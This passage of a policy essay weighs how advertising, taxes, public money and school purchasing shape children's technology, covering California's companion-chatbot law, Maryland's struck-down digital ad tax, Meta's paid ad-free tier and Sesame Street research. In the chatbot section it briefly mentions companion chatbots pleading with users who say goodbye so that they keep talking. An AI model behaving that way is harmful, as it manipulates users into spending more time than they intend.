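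The usual objection to restricting ads to minors is that free services for children depend on advertising. The natural experiments with children's games and YouTube videos support this objection, but it is much weaker for Instagram. A small developer may stop making children's games when ad prices fall, but Meta would still want teenagers as future adult users. A ban on all ads to minors would therefore reduce the incentive to hold their attention without eliminating it.

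### Companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it could cover a general assistant as well as an app sold as a companion. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and take steps to keep chatbots from producing sexual images for minors. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for adults too.

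A rule requiring reminders every three hours is unlikely to affect many people. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT. The reminders would reach the few people who talk to a chatbot all evening, but they may be the least willing to take a break when software suggests one.

An early version of California's bill addressed the incentive more directly. It would have required companies to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or otherwise encouraging people to use them more, but lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill. A ban on encouraging use would have been hard to apply, since good answers also bring people back. But a narrower rule against chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye would be easy enough to test with an audit like De Freitas and colleagues'.

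California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products. The objection has some force, because a total ban could also stop children from using chatbots as tutors. New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised conversations with children avoids most of this problem, because children can still use chatbots for homework.

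Rules for social media could also push teenagers towards chatbots. That doesn't seem to have happened in Australia, where *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in chatbot use. But most Australian children hadn't left social media, so they had little extra time to spend on chatbots. The Meta settlement would be a better test if its limits work. It provides for new rivals that attract enough teenagers, but excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot, so teenagers could replace their lost Instagram time with a companion app that wouldn't have to limit their use.

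## Would other ways of paying for technology serve children better?

The Meta settlement limits how long teenagers can spend on Instagram, but Meta can still sell advertising during that time. Other proposals would change who pays for the technology. A government could tax advertising so heavily that platforms charge users instead, or it could fund children's products itself. Families could pay to avoid ads, and schools could buy software for their pupils.

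### Taxing digital advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, propose that the United States take 50% of a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. Subscription income would be exempt. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can easily move profits to low-tax countries. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon took in about $250 billion from US advertising in 2025, according to Nick Johnson's *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* (2026). If the three companies kept their businesses as they are, the tax would raise about $125 billion a year from them alone. Acemoglu and Johnson propose the tax to get companies to stop depending on ads, not to raise money.

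Suppose a platform earns $55 a year per user from ads. If it charged $120 a year instead and 30% of its users stayed, it would earn $36 for each original user, so ads are more profitable. A 10% tax on ad revenue would leave it with $49.50 per user, and it would keep its ads. It would switch to subscriptions only if the tax exceeded about 35%. If only 20% of users would pay the fee, subscriptions would bring in $24 per original user, and the platform would keep its ads even under a 50% tax, which would leave it with $27.50.

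The tax would have much less effect on a platform that kept its ads. If an endless feed brings in an extra $3 a month per user, the platform would still gain $1.50 after tax, so it would keep the feed. The tax would mainly stop projects that are expensive to develop. A ranking project that costs $40 million and raises ad revenue by $60 million would make $20 million without the tax but lose $10 million with it. This partly supports Acemoglu and Johnson's hope that a tax would redirect AI research towards tools that help workers and inform citizens. It would also stop some good projects that depend on ads, as happened when new rules cut the advertising revenue of children's games and videos.

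The economist Paul Romer proposed a different version, which would tax large companies at higher rates. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* calculates that a company with $60 billion of US advertising revenue would owe roughly $22 billion. If it split in two, each half would owe $5 billion, saving $12 billion a year in total. But Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that breaking up Meta would help if Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all kept the same business model. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, more competition for users' limited time can even make platforms more addictive.

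An earlier proposal for an advertising tax, published by Project Syndicate, would set a higher rate for content promoted to people under 21 and spend the proceeds on mental health. The higher rate would make children less profitable than adults. When that happened on YouTube in 2020, some creators shifted away from making content for children. A tax at the same rate for every audience would avoid this problem.

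The main objection to a heavy tax on ads is that it might push platforms to charge users instead, and many people could lose access. In the example, 70% of users do, and children in poor families would probably be among them. Acemoglu and Johnson point to Substack, where writers can offer some posts free without ads and charge for the rest, but network effects make that harder for a social network. If platforms kept their ads, they might pass the tax on to advertisers. Brookings gives the example of a local restaurant that would have to pay more to advertise online.

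### What Maryland's tax has shown

Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021. It applied to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and $1 million in digital advertising revenue in the state, at rates from 2.5% to 10%. Lawmakers expected about $250 million a year for school reform, according to Maryland Matters' *Digital ad sales tax struck down in Maryland* (2026). Brookings reports that the tax raised only $93 million in 2022 and $82.5 million in 2023.

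On 14 August 2026, the Maryland Tax Court struck the tax down and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock. A federal law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, forbids states to tax online commerce if they don't tax similar things offline. The state argued in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) that digital advertising is a new industry, unlike billboards and newspaper ads. The court disagreed but acknowledged that this might change as technology develops, according to the tax-software company Avalara (2026). The court also found constitutional violations, partly because the rates depended on worldwide revenue, according to ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). Maryland's comptroller intends to appeal, according to Morrow's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026). The state had collected about $535.5 million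 by July and left it unspent during the cases, so schools have not yet benefited from it.

The ruling is a serious obstacle for other states with similar taxes, but it matters less for Acemoglu and Johnson's proposal because the Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts states, not Congress. Maryland's experience also doesn't show whether a tax can change a business model, since companies had little reason to redesign a worldwide service over a tax of at most 10% of what they earned in one state.

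The same is true of most other digital taxes. Britain's 2% tax on search engines, social media and online marketplaces raised about £800 million in 2024–25, but a company that keeps 98% of its revenue is unlikely to give up ads. Since January 2026, Chicago has charged social media companies 50 cents a month per active user to pay for mental health services. The charge is the same whether someone scrolls for ten minutes a day or five hours, so it doesn't reduce what companies earn from extra time and, if anything, makes light users less profitable.

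Nick Johnson, whose institute favours these taxes, makes a more modest argument, and one harder to dispute, that the tax system slightly favours services funded by ads because most states charge sales tax on at least some streaming subscriptions but not on advertising. Hawaii and New Mexico have taxed all advertising for decades without controversy. A tax that treats online and offline ads alike should also be easier to defend under the federal law that defeated Maryland's.

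Foreign governments face a different obstacle in US trade pressure. Canada dropped a planned 3% tax on digital revenue after President Trump said he would end trade talks over it.

### Paying Meta not to show ads

In November 2023, Meta gave users in the European Union a choice between accepting personalised ads and paying for ad-free Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2024) reports that the subscription originally cost as much as €12.99 a month, and that Meta later proposed cutting it to €5.99. A user who can't afford the fee hasn't freely agreed to share her data, and the board that represents Europe's privacy regulators concluded that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent by offering only those two options.

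Meta added a third option in November 2024, a free version with less personalised ads. In April 2025, the European Commission still fined Meta €200 million for the original offer because it gave users no equivalent service that used less of their data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). The Commission announced in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) that Meta would present a revised choice in January 2026.

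BEUC (2026), which represents consumer groups in Europe, objected to both the 2024 and 2026 versions. It says the 2024 version placed the new option late in the process and described it in unclear language. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for settling such questions with Meta behind closed doors. Britain has been more permissive. Barczentewicz, in *Why is Meta offering cheaper and simpler "pay or consent" in the UK?*, reports that users there can pay £2.99 a month or accept personalised ads, with no third option.

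The European dispute is about data and consent, and its outcome has little effect on how much time people spend on Meta's platforms. Subscribers avoid the ads, but Meta still has reason to design the feed for the users who see them. Meta got nearly all its revenue from advertising in 2025, the second full year of its ad-free subscription in Europe.

The free option with less personalised ads may do more to reduce time spent. Fortune (2024) reports that people who choose it get ad breaks they can't skip for a few seconds. Short waits and poorly matched ads reduced use in the Danish and Facebook experiments. But neither experiment tested Meta's new option, and a break in the middle of a session may not have the same effect as a wait at the start.

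Paid tiers are a particularly poor way to protect children. A 14-year-old has little money, and a family with three teenagers would pay about €216 a year at €5.99 a month each. EU law already bans ads based on minors' personal data, so the parents would mainly be paying for fewer interruptions.

### Public money and *Sesame Street*

*Sesame Street* first aired in November 1969 to prepare poor children for school. The federal government paid about half of its initial budget of roughly $8 million, and the Carnegie and Ford foundations contributed much of the rest. Its makers tested whether children looked away from the screen, because they wanted to hold children's attention long enough to teach them letters and numbers. They earned no extra advertising money if a child watched for another hour.

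*Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (Kearney and Levine, 2016) used accidental differences in television reception to measure the effects of *Sesame Street*. Only about two-thirds of Americans lived where they could receive the show. More than half of the stations that carried it used ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels, whose signals didn't travel as far, and only 54% of households with a television had a set that could receive them. A child's chance of seeing the show therefore depended partly on the location and channel of the nearest station, which regulators had decided years before.

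Kearney and Levine used the technical details of each station to estimate the share of households in each county that could receive the show. They then compared children who were under school age in 1969 with older children, in counties with good and bad reception. If good reception merely went along with good schools, the older children in counties with good reception should have done better too.

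In the 1980 census, about 20% of the children in the sample were behind the right school year for their age. Raising coverage by 30 percentage points, roughly the gap between a county with weak reception and one with strong reception, reduced that share by 3.2 points, or about 16%. The reduction was larger for boys, at 3.8 points, and in disadvantaged counties, at 5.8 points where two-thirds of household heads hadn't finished high school. Children who were already at school when the show began had no such advantage.

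These are effects of being able to receive the show. Not every child who could receive it watched, so the effect on viewers was probably larger. An experiment in 1970–71 had already found large gains among viewers. The Educational Testing Service gave some low-income families in Los Angeles and Winston-Salem the equipment to receive the show and encouraged their children to watch. Those children's vocabulary scores improved by 0.36 SD relative to other children's in the study, though the encouragement may also have helped.

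The study has weaknesses. The census didn't record where people had lived in 1969, so Kearney and Levine had to assume that those still in their state of birth hadn't moved far. They also had to leave out people in thinly populated counties, about half the sample. They found no effect on finishing high school, and the estimated gain in adult wages, about 0.9%, was hard to distinguish from chance. The wage estimate is close to what they had expected from the early gains, so the study can't rule out a small lasting benefit. *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019), the published version, likewise calls the school results clearest for boys.

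Levine puts the cost of *Sesame Street* at a few dollars per child per year in *New study finds "Sesame Street" improves school readiness* (2015). Officials in the Nixon administration asked why they should spend over $1,000 per child on Head Start, the federal preschool programme, when the show cost 65 cents. The programme's director replied by asking how long a poor child would have to watch *Sesame Street* to get her teeth filled. The Heckman Equation's *Lessons from Sesame Street* also warns that the study doesn't show that television can replace preschool.

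It would be hard to repeat this success today. In 1970 only 9% of American three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds went to preschool, and the show's rivals were mostly cartoons. In some poor neighbourhoods, nearly 90% of children watched it. Kearney says in the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019) that no single show could dominate like that now. Public money can pay for a reading app but can't ensure that children use it, because the app has to compete on the same tablet with an endless feed of clips whose owner earns more the longer children watch.

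Public funding also depends on politicians. In July 2025, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had set aside for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to public television and radio stations. The next month, the corporation announced that it would shut down. A company funded by advertising doesn't face the risk that a change of government will end its funding. But many parents would rather have elected officials and educators argue openly about what is good for children than leave it to a ranking formula.

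Public money can still produce software that works. ASSISTments is a free maths homework tool developed at Worcester Polytechnic Institute with federal research grants. It gives pupils immediate feedback and shows teachers what their pupils got wrong. Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues randomly assigned 43 schools in Maine to use ASSISTments or carry on as usual, and found that it raised 13-year-olds' test scores by 0.18 SD. These pupils, unlike a toddler with a tablet, used the software because a teacher had set the homework.

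### What schools and parents can judge

A school that pays a fixed price per pupil gives the developer no reason to prolong a lesson. At $9 per child, schools could fund the development of the reading tutor in the earlier example. But if the developer sends the school a chart of minutes used, and the school renews the contract because the minutes are high, the developer again has a reason to prolong lessons.

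Schools that judge a product by children's marks can still easily choose the wrong one if the marks come from work done with the product. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish secondary pupils practise maths with or without an AI chatbot. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those who used an ordinary one did 48% better in the practice sessions but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Another version, which gave hints and withheld the answers, improved practice marks by 127% and largely avoided the harm in the exam, but didn't raise exam marks.

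Most schools couldn't run such a test themselves. A simple trial needs about 480 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.18 SD, and more if it randomises whole schools. A country or a large state can pay for one trial and share the results with every school. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that the government helped set up, pays independent evaluators to run trials in schools and publishes the results even when a programme fails. If a trial costs $1 million and informs purchases for a million children, it adds $1 per child to the price of a $9 tutor.

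Independent testing could also help developers of good products by showing buyers that the products are good. But trials take time, and an AI product may have changed several times before the results come out. A buyer could require the company to test each major new version, but small developers would find that expensive.

Parents have even less evidence than schools for judging an app, since they can see that a child is absorbed in it but not what she would have learned without it. A badge such as "Teacher Approved" helps only if whoever awards it checks the right things. All 20 of the popular apps with that badge that Krahl and colleagues examined had deceptive design. A standard that banned forced ads and purchases pushed by friendly characters would be much easier to check than a claim about learning, and parents could rely on it sooner.

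### Comparing the options

| | Does it remove the reward for time spent? | Who pays? | Who is left out? | Who decides what is good for children? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy advertising tax** | Only if the company switches to flat fees | Users who subscribe, or advertisers and platforms if ads remain | Families who can't afford the fees | Mostly companies and the parents who pay them |
| **Paid tier without ads** | Only for subscribers, who usually share a feed with everyone else | Families | Anyone who can't pay still sees ads | The platform |
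| **Public or charitable funding** | Yes, for the products it funds | Taxpayers and donors | Children without a device, or whose needs the funders overlook | Public bodies, foundations and educators |
| **School purchasing** | Yes, unless renewals depend on use | Usually taxpayers | Children whose schools don't buy | School officials, with or without trial evidence |

Public funding and school purchasing look like the best ways to get useful technology built, because they pay for benefits that advertisers won't fund. However, they don't change existing platforms such as Instagram. A heavy tax is the only option here that might change how the largest platforms earn money, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

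Governments could tax advertising and spend the money on children's technology. Nick Johnson estimates that states could raise $16 billion to $27 billion a year by taxing advertising at their ordinary sales-tax rates. One percent of the lower figure would pay for sixteen reading tutors at $10 million each. But a tax at ordinary sales-tax rates wouldn't persuade platforms to give up ads, and if a higher tax did, revenue would fall as they dropped them. A state that relied on the money for its schools, as Maryland planned to, would lose school funding whenever people spent less time looking at ads.
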